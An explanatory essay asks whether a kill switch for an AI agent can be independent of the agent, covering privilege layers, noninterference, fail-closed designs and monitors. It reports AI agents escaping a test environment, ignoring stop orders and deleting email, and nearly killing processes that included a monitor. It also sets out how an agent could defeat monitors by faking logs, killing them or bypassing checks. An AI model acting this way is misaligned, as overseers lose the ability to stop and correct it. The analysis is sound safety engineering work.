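# Can a Software Halt Mechanism Be Independent of the System It Halts, and What Does Hardware Separation Add?

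## The parts of a halt mechanism and the layers of a computer

A halt mechanism is everything people need to stop a computer system they no longer want running. Newspapers and lawmakers usually call it a kill switch. A few halt mechanisms are purely physical, like a relay that cuts the mains. Most are at least partly software, which has to run on a computer, often the same one that runs the system it is meant to stop. This raises the questions of whether a software halt mechanism can ever be beyond its target's influence, and what an operator gains by moving it to another machine or into separate hardware.

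Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a server in a data centre. The agent consists of a language model, which runs on the server's AI chips, and a harness, an ordinary program that passes instructions to the model, stores its memory and carries out the actions it proposes. The harness runs in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and gives it access to only part of the machine. The agent writes and runs code and connects to other computers over the network. An operator wants to be able to stop the agent at any moment, even mid-task. The target system, which is what the operator has to halt, is the agent and every program it has started.

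That definition includes the harness because an operator who shuts off only the model stops the part that is easiest to replace. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness that loses its connection to one company's model can switch to another company's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the internet guarantees a halt, since a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. His conclusion would hold for a harness that nobody can find, but it is too strong here because the operator knows which server the harness is on.

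The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Two days later, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill to require off switches in the most powerful AI systems.

### Trigger, decision, actuator, restart

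Engineers who build oil platforms and chemical plants standardly divide a shutdown system into three parts. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists them as initiators (sensors and pushbuttons), a logic solver (the controller) and final elements (valves, relays, motors). In one example, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank and the controller compares the reading with a preset limit. When the pressure exceeds the limit, the controller sends an "off" signal that closes a shutdown valve.

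Nearly the same division applies to computers. The trigger is the signal or condition that starts a halt, such as an alarm, a human order or an expired timer. The decision is the judgement, made by a person or a program, that the trigger warrants a stop. A component that both observes the target system and judges whether to halt it is a monitor. The actuator carries out the stop.

A halt mechanism for a computer also needs to control restarts, because restarting a program is easy and often automatic. Machine builders face a milder form of this problem. Machinery guidance published by NIST, the US standards institute, requires that releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine. In a data centre, restarts are often controlled by an orchestrator, a program that distributes containers over many servers. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone,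 2017) explains that staff tell the orchestrator how many containers of a given kind should be running, and that some configurations restart containers on new servers when the old ones fail. Suppose the operator in the running example pulls the server's plug. An orchestrator configured this way treats the unpowered server as failed and starts the agent's container on another server, so the agent is running again even though the actuator worked.

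The parts of a halt mechanism can sit in different places, so some may be external while others are not. Suppose the company's monitor runs on a second server, out of the agent's reach, and reads log files that the harness writes. When it finds something alarming, it notifies an engineer, who sends a stop command to a small program on the agent's own server, and that program ends the container. The decision is external, but the actuator shares a machine with the target system, and the evidence behind the trigger comes from the target system itself. A vendor could truthfully describe the whole as external monitoring with a human in charge. The parts may also belong to different institutions. Under the American bill, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would give the order and the company would carry it out.

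Under Lundteigen's strict rule, a plant's safety systems are independent of one another only if each has its own initiators, logic solver and final elements. If two of them close the same valve, they are only partly independent, even if each has its own device for operating that valve. The rule is about two safeguards, while the running example is about a safeguard and the thing it guards against, but the same part-by-part inspection suits both.

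### Layers and privilege

A computer is a stack of layers with unequal power, so it matters which layer each part of a halt mechanism is in. The table goes from the top layer to the bottom.

| Layer | What it is in the running example | What a halt at this layer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A running program: the harness, and each program the agent starts | The program exits by itself |
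| Operating-system kernel | The core of the operating system, which shares out processor time, memory and devices among processes | The kernel ends the process |
| Hypervisor | Software beneath operating systems that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones (many servers have none) | The hypervisor switches off the virtual machine |
| Firmware | Software stored in the hardware itself, which starts the machine and runs its components | The firmware resets the machine or turns it off |
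| Chip | The main processor and the AI chips, which execute the instructions | The chip stops executing |
| Power supply | The current that all the rest depends on | Someone or something cuts the current |

The table omits containers because a container is not a separate layer. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017) describes an application in a container as a single operating-system process. Two features of the Linux kernel confine it. Namespaces give the process its own view of files, users, network connections and other processes. Control groups limit the processor time, memory and other resources it may use. Because the kernel enforces the boundary around the agent, that boundary is only as strong as the kernel. The boundary also had gaps by design. In 2017, namespaces did not yet cover hardware devices, including AI chips, so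 operators had to restrict access to those devices by other means.

Privilege is the authority to perform operations that are closed to ordinary programs, such as changing which memory a process may use. The processor enforces privilege by running in one of several modes, and certain instructions do not work in the mode for ordinary programs. If the harness tries one, the processor raises a fault and passes control to the kernel. When the harness needs something from a more privileged layer, such as writing a file, it makes a system call, which transfers control to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel checks the request, does the work and returns control to the harness. Intel-type processors number their modes as rings, with the kernel in ring 0 and applications in ring 3. Engineers later informally placed the hypervisor in "ring −1" and some kinds of firmware below that. ARM processors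 number their levels in the opposite direction, so a higher number means more privilege.

A lower layer can overrule a higher one because the higher layer needs what the lower one supplies, and the hardware prevents the higher layer from interfering with the lower. A process, for example, needs processor time. A hardware timer interrupts it many times a second and returns control to the kernel, which picks the process that runs next. The kernel can end the harness by never picking it again and taking back its memory. Linux also has a signal called SIGTERM, which lets a process run its own code in response so that it can save its work. A programmer may write that code so that the process carries on regardless, so a stop button that sends SIGTERM depends on how the harness was written. A stop button that sends SIGKILL depends on the kernel instead, because that signal never reaches the process's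 code.

Below the kernel, a hypervisor can likewise suspend a virtual machine without relying on the kernel inside it. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as operating separately from the operating system and the firmware and allowing remote control even when the server is shut down. Administrators can use it to switch the server off and on over a network, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. The controller still needs power, so it works on a shut-down server only while the server is plugged in, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*.

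This order of precedence holds only while the lower layer works as its designers intended and nobody in a higher layer has gained control of it. Chandramouli's security analysis assumes an attacker who has taken over the application in a container through a flaw or a careless setting and can then compromise the kernel. An agent with an administrator's password would not need a flaw. Lower layers are also less selective. The kernel can end one process without stopping others, whereas a power relay shuts off the whole server, including any payroll system running alongside the agent. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that pulling the plug in a single building "could be trivially easy", but that shutting off a data centre also stops everything else customers are doing there.

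In security engineering, the trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. Everything outside it can misbehave without breaking the protection. "Trusted" means that people have to rely on these components, whether or not the components are trustworthy. The smaller the base, the more likely it is that someone can examine all of it.

The base differs from one halt to another on the same server. If an engineer at home orders the kernel to end the harness, the base includes the processor, the firmware, any hypervisor, the kernel, the program that receives the order, the network in between and the system that verifies the engineer's identity. If a technician pulls the plug, the base is very small, though the technician must know about every other power source. Lundteigen writes that on oil platforms, the emergency shutdown system responds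 to the most severe events by disconnecting the backup batteries as well, after a delay. A simple actuator does not simplify the trigger. If the technician acts on a warning from a monitor, the base also includes the monitor and whatever supplies its data.

### Four ways to stop

The most familiar kind of halt is one that a person orders, for example by pressing the red emergency stop button beside an escalator. In the running example, the operator types a command. Under the EU's rules for machines that lift people (text on EUR-Lex), the controls inside the carrier override all others except the emergency stop. The weakness of this kind of halt is that a person has to notice the trouble in time.

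A halt triggered by detection doesn't have to wait for a person. A household circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current gets too high, even if nobody is home. This is a conditional halt, meaning that it depends on what the target system is doing, and it can be no more reliable than the measurement that triggers it. The same EU rules require larger lifting machines to have devices that prevent dangerous movements when the load is too heavy. On a crane, the device can compare the load's weight with a set limit. Misbehavior by an AI agent is much harder to measure, and the monitor has to infer it from logs, network traffic or the model's output.

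A halt can also be triggered by a timer or by a missing heartbeat, a signal that must keep arriving for the system to keep running. Many lawnmowers stop when the user lets go of the bar on the handle. EU law requires similar hold-to-run controls on much lifting machinery, and it requires rail vehicles in mines to stop if the driver is no longer in control. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving AI agents credentials that expire after a set time. With a plain timer, the credential expires whether the agent has behaved well or badly, so no monitor has to judge its behavior. If the harness sends a heartbeat, a missing signal indicates a crash, but the signal will keep arriving while an agent works smoothly at the wrong task. If the operator sends the heartbeat, the agent stops when the operator stops sending it.

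Finally, an operator can withhold something the target system needs, such as permission, network access or power. A bank can stop a purchase by declining the card payment, without having to restrain the customer. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, applies this method to AI research jobs. Each job gets an ID number from Control Room when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system determines that the job should stop, Control Room records it as terminated, and the engine denies its further requests within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. The monitor, the record of permissions and the actuator are in three different places, all outside the job's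 own code, which OpenAI considers too scattered and changeable to rely on for safety.

Human orders, detections and expired timers are triggers, while withholding is a kind of actuator, so real mechanisms combine them. Control Room combines detection with withheld permission, and Sherlock's credentials combine a timer with withheld permission. The combination also determines what happens when the halt mechanism breaks down. If the operator's only tool is a command that ends the harness, a broken command channel leaves the agent running. Control Room fails closed, meaning that a failure of the mechanism stops the target system. When the service is unavailable, the inference engine denies every request, including those from harmless jobs.

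## What independence means and whether it can be complete

Control Room is separate from the jobs it stops, so it is fair to call it independent of them. But engineers use "independent" in at least four senses, and a halt mechanism can be independent of its target system in one sense while depending heavily on it in another.

### Four senses of the word

A halt is causally independent of the target system if nothing the target does changes whether the halt happens. People usually have this kind of independence in mind when they ask whether an AI agent could tamper with its own off switch.

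Two components fail independently, in the statistical sense, if the probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities of failure. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software maker's guide to the terms of a safety standard for road vehicles, describes two ways failures can be dependent. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail, while in a common-cause failure, a single event makes both fail. A faulty software update would be a common cause if it made the agent misbehave and also crashed the monitor on the second server. The monitor would then be down just when the operator needed it.

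The same standard uses a separate term, "freedom from interference", for something closer to the causal sense. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes its definition as the absence of cascading failures, so the faulty update would not violate it. The term fits AI agents imperfectly, because a cascade has to begin with a failure and an agent that edits the monitor's settings may be running without any fault.

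Evidential independence means the verdict does not depend on the target's own reports. The monitor on the second server lacks this independence because it reads log files that the harness writes. A meter on the server's power cable would collect evidence independently of the harness, but its readings would reveal little about what the agent was doing.

A halt is organisationally independent if the people who build and control it are not those responsible for the system it halts. The vehicle standard accepts this as an alternative meaning of independence, which Ansys describes as "organizational separation of the parties performing an action". But separate people can still rely on the same evidence. If the company hired an outside firm to watch the agent and gave it the harness's logs, the firm's staff would be free of the company's pressures but would still see only what the harness recorded.

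US regulators have separate design criteria for a nuclear plant protection system's independence, its failure modes and its separation from the control system, as listed in GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*.

### Noninterference

The causal sense has an exact version. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, represent a system as a machine with users, who may be people or programs. Each command from a user can move the machine from one state to another, and what a user sees depends on the state. One group of users is noninterfering with a second group if deleting all of the first group's commands from the history never changes what the second group sees:

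out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

Here w is a sequence of commands from all the users, purge(w) is w without the first group's commands, and out(w, u) is what user u sees after w. The equation must hold for every sequence w and every user u in the second group.

For a halt, the first group is the agent and every program it has started, and the second is the actuator, which receives either "stop" or "carry on". Suppose the operator starts the agent, the agent writes a file, a clock ticks, the agent deletes a customer database, and the clock ticks again. Removing the agent's commands leaves only the start and the two ticks. If the mechanism always stops the agent at the second tick, the actuator receives "stop" with or without those commands. If a monitor instead orders the stop because the database was deleted, the actuator receives "stop" after the full history and "carry on" after the shortened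 one, so the agent has interfered with the halt by triggering it.

Noninterference has a direction, so a halt mechanism may act on the agent while the agent does not interfere with the mechanism. Rushby (1992) points out in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that forbidding one party to interfere with another also forbids it to do so through an intermediary. If an agent influences the monitor, which then instructs the actuator, the agent has interfered with the actuator.

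The definition compares histories, so a log of a single run cannot establish noninterference, and engineers have to prove it from the design. Even a proof needs careful reading. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found that the specifications of noninterference differed across a range of formally verified systems, often in small ways that complicate what each one means for security.

Human operators complicate this test. If the operator counts as an outside user, the operator's stop command stays in the history when the agent's commands are deleted. Every manual halt then passes, even if the operator acted only because of something the agent displayed. To avoid this, the model has to include the operator in the system, so that the decision to type "stop" may change when the agent's commands are deleted. Goguen and Meseguer's definition of a system allows this because it covers manual procedures.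 McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, warns that the proper treatment of causes in models of this kind is "very tricky".

### Protection is less than noninterference

Ten years before Goguen and Meseguer's paper, the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, even if some of them were malicious. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

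1. It must be tamperproof, since otherwise an attacker could simply change it.
2. It must always be invoked. Any program that is exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check during most of the operating system's work, including work on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, so treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements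 either.

All three requirements make sense for a halt mechanism. The agent should be unable to alter it, every request that needs permission should pass through it, and engineers should be able to examine all of it. Anderson assumed that other measures would identify users reliably, secure the building and protect the communication lines. An operator sending a stop command needs these measures too.

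A mechanism could meet every one of these conditions and still fail noninterference. For example, a tamperproof monitor that reads the harness's logs will produce different results when the harness writes different logs, and those logs may be false.

Rushby proved that two conditions together guarantee noninterference. The first is that access control works as intended, so that each party's actions depend only on storage locations it may read and change only locations it may alter. The first is not enough on its own. The second is that wherever one party may alter a location that another may read, the policy permits the first party to interfere with the second. To use the theorem to show that the agent cannot interfere with the monitor, engineers would have to ensure that the monitor reads nothing the agent can write. The log file violates this requirement even when access control works as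 intended, because the access rules let the harness write the log and the monitor read it.

### The argument against complete independence

The trouble with the log file might look like a flaw in one design. There is an argument that it affects every halt that depends on the target's behaviour:

1. A halt mechanism must be able to act on the target system.
2. A conditional halt must respond to what the target system does.
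3. Whatever a conditional halt responds to, the target system can influence.
4. Therefore every conditional halt fails noninterference by design, wherever its parts are located.

Premise 1 is true of any halt that works, but it rules out only complete isolation, in which neither side affects the other. It is compatible with noninterference, which requires only that the target not influence the halt. For example, a power relay can cut off a server that has no means of affecting the relay.

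Premise 2 follows from the definition of a conditional halt. An earthquake sensor that shuts down a data centre is an apparent counterexample, because the agent cannot influence the condition that triggers the halt. But that condition has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, so the sensor will never stop an agent for misbehaving.

Premise 3 could mean that the target's behaviour makes some difference to the signal, or that the target can produce any signal. The weaker claim is nearly unavoidable, because a signal that stayed the same whatever the target did would carry no information about the target. It is also enough for the argument, because noninterference fails if deleting the target's actions changes the outcome in even one possible history. So the argument is sound, but because the stronger claim is often false, it does not prove that a target can evade every conditional halt.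 The argument also does not depend on the theory of undecidability, which concerns what one program can determine about another.

Some examples help separate the two claims. The argument does not apply to a fixed timer, because the timer's halt is not conditional. The timer must run on a clock that the agent cannot adjust. Expiring credentials qualify only if the agent cannot renew them by asking. The argument also does not apply to a person who pulls the plug at random, provided the choice really is random. Someone who rolls a die every hour to decide whether to halt the agent, but skips the roll when the agent seems to be doing useful work, has made the halt conditional.

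A person who monitors an agent on a screen still depends on it, even if that person is shrewd, works for another organisation and can cut the power, because what appears on the screen depends on the agent. Some dependence is necessary, since watching would be pointless if nothing the agent did could change the watcher's decision.

A one-way data link, which physically carries data in only one direction, does not make a conditional halt mechanism noninterfering. If the link runs from the agent's server to the monitor, the agent receives no replies over it and cannot use it to find out how the monitor reacts. But the agent's data still reaches the monitor, which is the influence noninterference rules out. If the link runs the other way, the mechanism can send a stop command but learns nothing about the agent over the link. It can then be noninterfering, but it lacks the information a conditional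 halt needs.

A smoke alarm's target is the fire, and the alarm fails noninterference completely because deleting the fire from the history silences it. The alarm is still useful because most house fires cannot burn without producing smoke, although an alcohol flame produces little. The quality of a conditional halt therefore depends on how hard it is for the target to do harm without producing the signal. A harness can easily write a harmless-looking log entry, but an agent that needs hours of heavy computation cannot do the work without drawing power.

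### What unconditional halts cost

Some systems stop on schedule, whatever their monitors report. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a service that runs as several copies on different machines and gives correct answers as long as fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within a certain period. An attacker could corrupt the copies one by one, and a corrupted copy may appear to behave properly. Each copy therefore restarts at regular intervals as part of a recovery procedure, whether or not anyone suspects it. A watchdog timer interrupts the machine and passes control to a small recovery program in read-only memory.

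An attacker must not be able to change the timer. Castro and Liskov note that some hardware let software reset the timer, and they propose a physical switch to prevent this. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, identify the same weakness in recovery schedules that rely on a machine's own clock, since a compromised copy can slow its clock to delay its recovery. They move the scheduling into a separate subsystem with its own isolated network.

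Even a perfectly protected timer usually stops the target too late or for no reason. If an operator shuts down an agent once a day, and harm is equally likely to begin at any moment, the harm continues for 12 hours on average. Sousa and colleagues note that a malicious copy can flood the network between recoveries while the healthy copies can do little about it. Random halts have the same weakness. If someone rolls a die every hour and cuts the power on a six, a harmful agent has about an 11% chance of surviving 12 rolls, and a harmless job that has to last through four rolls has about a 52% chance of losing power.

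More frequent halts shorten the delay but interrupt work more often. Castro and Liskov achieved a period of vulnerability of 2 to 10 minutes with little slowdown, but the copies of their service could cover for one another. The company in the running example has only one agent, so every halt interrupts its work. If the agent resumes from saved files, those files may also contain whatever went wrong.

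Copies are not a complete answer either, because only a limited number can be down at once. By Sousa and colleagues' formulas, one common kind of replicated service needs at least six copies to tolerate one faulty copy while another recovers. If each recovery takes two minutes, recovering all six one at a time takes at least 12 minutes. Reserving time for urgent recoveries doubles that to 24.

The combined design includes urgent recoveries because a schedule alone is too slow. A copy recovers early if enough other copies report it to guarantee that at least one report comes from a healthy copy. This makes part of the mechanism conditional again and reintroduces errors, since a copy that is only overloaded can look faulty. The scheduled recoveries remain as a defence against undetected faults.

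### One-sided dependence

Security engineers often have to settle for less than noninterference. A login page must respond differently to a right and a wrong password, so its output depends on a secret. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and nondeducability* use passwords to illustrate why practical systems often need explicit exceptions to noninterference.

One possible exception for a halt is a named channel, which lets the agent affect the actuator only through the monitor. Rushby, adopting a definition by Haigh and Young, shows how to state this rule exactly. One deletes from the history only those agent actions that could not have reached the actuator through a later action by the monitor, rather than all of them. If, for every history, the actuator still receives the same instruction after this deletion, the agent cannot bypass the monitor.

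The other exception concerns the effect of the influence. Under one-sided dependence, the target system can bring a halt about but cannot prevent one. Let h(w) be 1 if a halt has occurred by the end of history w, and 0 if not. Noninterference would require h(w) to equal h(purge(w)). One-sided dependence requires only that

h(w) ≥ h(purge(w))

Independence means that the agent's actions don't prevent any halt that would have happened without them. The agent may still cause additional halts, for example by crashing something or setting off an alarm.

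Suppose a stop button sends the word "stop" along a wire. If the agent, or a careless electrician, disables the wire, the order never arrives and the agent carries on. If the wire instead normally carries a "continue" signal, and the actuator stops the agent when that signal ceases, disabling the wire causes a halt. According to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, railway engineers adopted this principle in the late nineteenth century so that a broken wire or failed relay made a signal show "stop".

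A controller that can mistake a lost signal for a normal reading can kill people. Machine Design's *Switch faults, worker crushed* (2006) includes a letter from an engineer working on a lawsuit over a machine with a single sensor. A signal from the sensor meant one condition and no signal meant the other, so the controller could not tell a broken wire from a normal reading. When damaged wiring cut off the signal, the machine crushed its operator. The engineer asked whether each condition should have had its own signal, so that the absence of both would reveal a fault. An engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2006) calls for designers to analyse what happens when a control signal or a component's power is lost.

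The same arrangement also stops the agent if the operator's computer crashes after sending the "continue" signal. Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net* (2025) describes a similar system for train drivers, who must regularly confirm that they are alert. If a confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the emergency brakes come on. Because Control Room fails closed, a job that crashed it would lose its own access to the model.

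Whether the inequality holds depends on what sends the heartbeat. If the harness itself sends it, deleting the agent's actions removes the heartbeat and causes a halt. The real agent prevents that halt by continuing to send the heartbeat, which violates the inequality.

A drawback of one-sided dependence is that anything that breaks the signal, even a loose cable, stops the agent. But if the actuator is stuck, losing the signal won't stop the agent. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes a machine protection system that checks itself and has a second way to switch off the machine if it finds a fault. Even that system is not completely fail-safe, because it still has some probability of failing when needed.

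The larger limitation is that one-sided dependence protects only halts that would have happened without the agent's actions. Suppose the agent corrupts customer records while its logs look like those of routine maintenance. The wire is intact, the monitor is running and the operator sees no reason to intervene. No halt would occur with or without the agent's actions, so both sides of the inequality are 0 and the condition holds while the damage continues. Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour can't be detected perfectly in general, because what counts as malicious depends on the application. They expect their detectors to catch viruses and worms because these usually have little or no intelligence with which to avoid being noticed, but the same can't be assumed of an AI agent.

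## Monitors that share a machine with the system they watch

Whether an agent can prevent a halt depends largely on what it shares with the halt mechanism. Two programs on one server share a processor, a power supply and the software they run on. A check inside the agent's program shares nearly everything with the agent. A halt command typed to the agent works only if the agent carries it out.

### Stop orders in the conversation

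In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting messages anyway. Screenshots in Futurism's *Safety Last* show her typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent wrote that it would keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The agent was running on that computer, and she ended it there.

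The approval rule and the stop orders failed for different reasons. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the loss of the approval rule to context compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, and this time the summary left out the rule. According to Ahmed, Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and the real one was much larger. Compaction does not explain why the stop orders failed, because she had just typed them.

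A typed order can fail in at least two ways. The harness may hold the message until the current round of work is over, so the model receives it too late. Or the model may receive the order and produce another deletion anyway, because the order is only more text in its input and nothing forces the output to comply. In both cases, the order is only a trigger, and the target system supplies the decision and the actuator.

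Better training makes an agent more likely to comply, but the halt still depends entirely on the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that remembered instructions less well during long runs, and reports that training a model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer.

### Checks in the agent's own program

Suppose the company adds a few lines to the harness that refuse any deletion of more than 100 records and end the run after 500 steps. These lines are ordinary code, so they take effect whatever text the model produces, and compaction can't erase them. But they still share the harness's memory, files and faults, so if the harness freezes, the step counter freezes too. If the agent writes a program and starts it separately, that program's deletions bypass the check, which violates Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism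 always be invoked. An agent with permission to edit the harness's files can also edit the check.

A lawsuit against Toyota shows how much can go wrong with this arrangement even when nothing in the system has a goal. In 2013 the software engineer Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a car that had accelerated without the driver's intent. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* describes the engine computer's software as 24 tasks, small programs that are all supposed to run all the time. One, known at the trial as Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open, and another moved the throttle to match. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr called Task X the "kitchen-sink" task because it did so much else as well.

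The software's five fail-safe modes, which ranged from limiting the throttle to shutting off the engine, were all in Task X. If a memory error killed that task, the throttle could stay at the last calculated opening, and neither the accelerator pedal nor the fail-safes would work.

Barr found that two other safeguards, both outside Task X, did little better. The first was a watchdog timer, which restarts the computer if the software stops checking in. The software checked in from a routine triggered by the clock, which could keep running after most of the tasks had stopped, so the check-ins showed only that this routine was working.

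The other safeguard was a separate monitor chip with its own software. Barr judged its three main checks useless once Task X had died, because they had no information about what the driver wanted. A further check on the chip could intervene, but only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task died had to release the pedal completely to trigger it. In one vehicle test, the task died with cruise control set to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. According to Barr, the chip received the signals it needed to detect that the driver was braking while the throttle stayed open. The chip was separate enough from the main processor, but its software made poor use of those signals.

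Two years before the trial, government investigators had judged the same electronics more favourably. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) covered more than 280,000 lines of code and found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. It credited the system with "multiple independent safety features". Ray LaHood, then transportation secretary, said there was no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). The only known causes were sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats.

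NASA's engineers had been more careful than LaHood. They wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", and one hypothetical cause they named was a software malfunction that the monitor fails to detect. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr maintained that his team had found what NASA was looking for. He also argued that NASA had worked from wrong information, including an assurance that the main processor's memory had hardware error correction.

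The cause of the Oklahoma crash is still uncertain. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, but he thought it more likely than not that Task X had died. Koopman (2014), the other software expert at the trial, cites 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver braked. The vehicle tests show what the car does after the task dies, but not how often the task dies on the road. The criticism of the design holds whatever caused the crash, because five fail-safes inside one task give no protection if that task dies.

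### A separate process

The company could instead run its monitor as a separate process on the agent's server. The kernel gives each process its own memory, so a crash in the harness no longer stops the monitor. But the monitor also can't stop the harness directly. It has to go through the kernel, which on Linux and other Unix-like systems sends the harness a signal, a short numbered message.

According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, a process can set in advance how it responds to most signals. It can accept the default action, ignore the signal, or name a handler, which is a function in its own code that runs when the signal arrives. For SIGTERM, the termination request, the default action is to end the process. A process can also block a signal, which delays it until the process unblocks it.

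Each time the kernel is about to return control to the harness, it checks whether a signal is waiting. If the harness has a handler for that signal, the kernel saves the harness's place and directs the processor to the handler's first instruction. If the handler returns without ending the harness, the harness resumes where it left off. The kernel runs the handler like any other code in the program and does not check whether it did what the sender wanted.

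A process has none of these choices with SIGKILL or SIGSTOP. SIGSTOP freezes a process so that an operator can examine it and perhaps let it continue.

Forcing a process to end can leave files half written, so operators usually try SIGTERM first. The tutorial *Signals* recommends starting with the least dangerous signal, and notes that the "kill" command sends SIGTERM unless the user specifies another. An engineer who runs "kill" with the harness's process number is therefore only requesting that it stop. A common compromise is to send SIGTERM, wait some seconds and then send SIGKILL. During the wait, the harness is still running its own code after receiving notice of the halt.

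The engineer also has to pick the right processes. Programs that the harness starts run as separate processes and may keep running after the harness ends. If the harness ignores SIGTERM, the programs it starts ignore it too, unless they change the setting. The kernel can signal a whole group of processes at once, but an operator who wants to be sure of stopping the target system should end the entire container.

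An agent can end its monitor with SIGKILL if both run under the same user account, because the kernel decides who may signal whom mainly by account. The agent might do this without intending to escape oversight. OpenAI describes a model working on a machine where many processes had become stuck. The model issued a command that would have forcibly ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it ran. That command would also have ended a monitor running under the same account. An agent that uses up the server's memory can end the monitor too, because Linux may respond to a shortage by ending a process, and that process may be the monitor.

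Running the monitor under its own account and reserving some memory for it deals with both problems, as long as the kernel enforces both measures. Neither the harness nor the monitor has power over the other on its own. The monitor can stop the harness with SIGKILL only because both processes depend on the kernel, which carries out the kill. If the agent gained control of the kernel, it could block SIGKILL.

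Security engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) observed that programs that look for signs of a break-in are easy to attack if they run as ordinary processes and the intruder has administrator privileges. Some developers had tried hiding the monitor with techniques much like those intruders use to hide themselves, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum considered this easy to defeat.

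They also pointed out that if such a monitor crashes, it can't freeze the whole computer until it recovers, because it needs the operating system to restart it. The computer therefore keeps running unmonitored, so the monitor fails open.

### A monitor inside the kernel

Many security products put part of the monitor in the kernel. There it can observe every system call and block a call before the kernel executes it. No ordinary process can end it with a signal.

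The monitor now shares the kernel's privileges with all other kernel code. Garfinkel and Rosenblum give the example of a processor feature that lets the kernel mark parts of its own memory as read-only, so that faulty code trying to overwrite them causes an error. Any code running in the kernel can remove the mark, so the protection is good at catching accidents but "relatively useless" against malicious code that has got into the kernel. Getting malicious code into the kernel was not especially hard in 2003, because operating systems offered administrators several ways to alter a running kernel, closing these off broke some legitimate programs, and people kept finding exploitable bugs.

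A monitor in the kernel can also do damage by accident. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that because the monitor and the kernel fail together, a serious fault in the monitor will often crash the whole system. This happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for Falcon, a product that watches for intrusions partly from inside the Windows kernel. While processing the update, which consisted of detection data, Falcon's kernel component tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

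Falcon was meant to stop intruders, but its crash also stopped the airlines' and hospitals' own work, so it was not a clean example of a halt mechanism failing closed. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of a Windows platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, where a crash leaves Windows running. If a halt mechanism crashes there, the agent will keep running too unless some other component notices that the monitor has stopped.

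### Beneath the operating system

A hypervisor lets a monitor run outside the kernel and still see the machine's state. Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran the monitored operating system in a virtual machine and attached their monitor, Livewire, to the hypervisor. They named the technique virtual machine introspection.

It depends on three abilities of a hypervisor. A hypervisor can prevent software in the virtual machine from altering anything outside it, so even an intruder who controls the kernel inside can't tamper with the monitor. It can read all of the virtual machine's memory and processor state. It can also pause the virtual machine when a particular event occurs, such as an attempt to overwrite protected memory.

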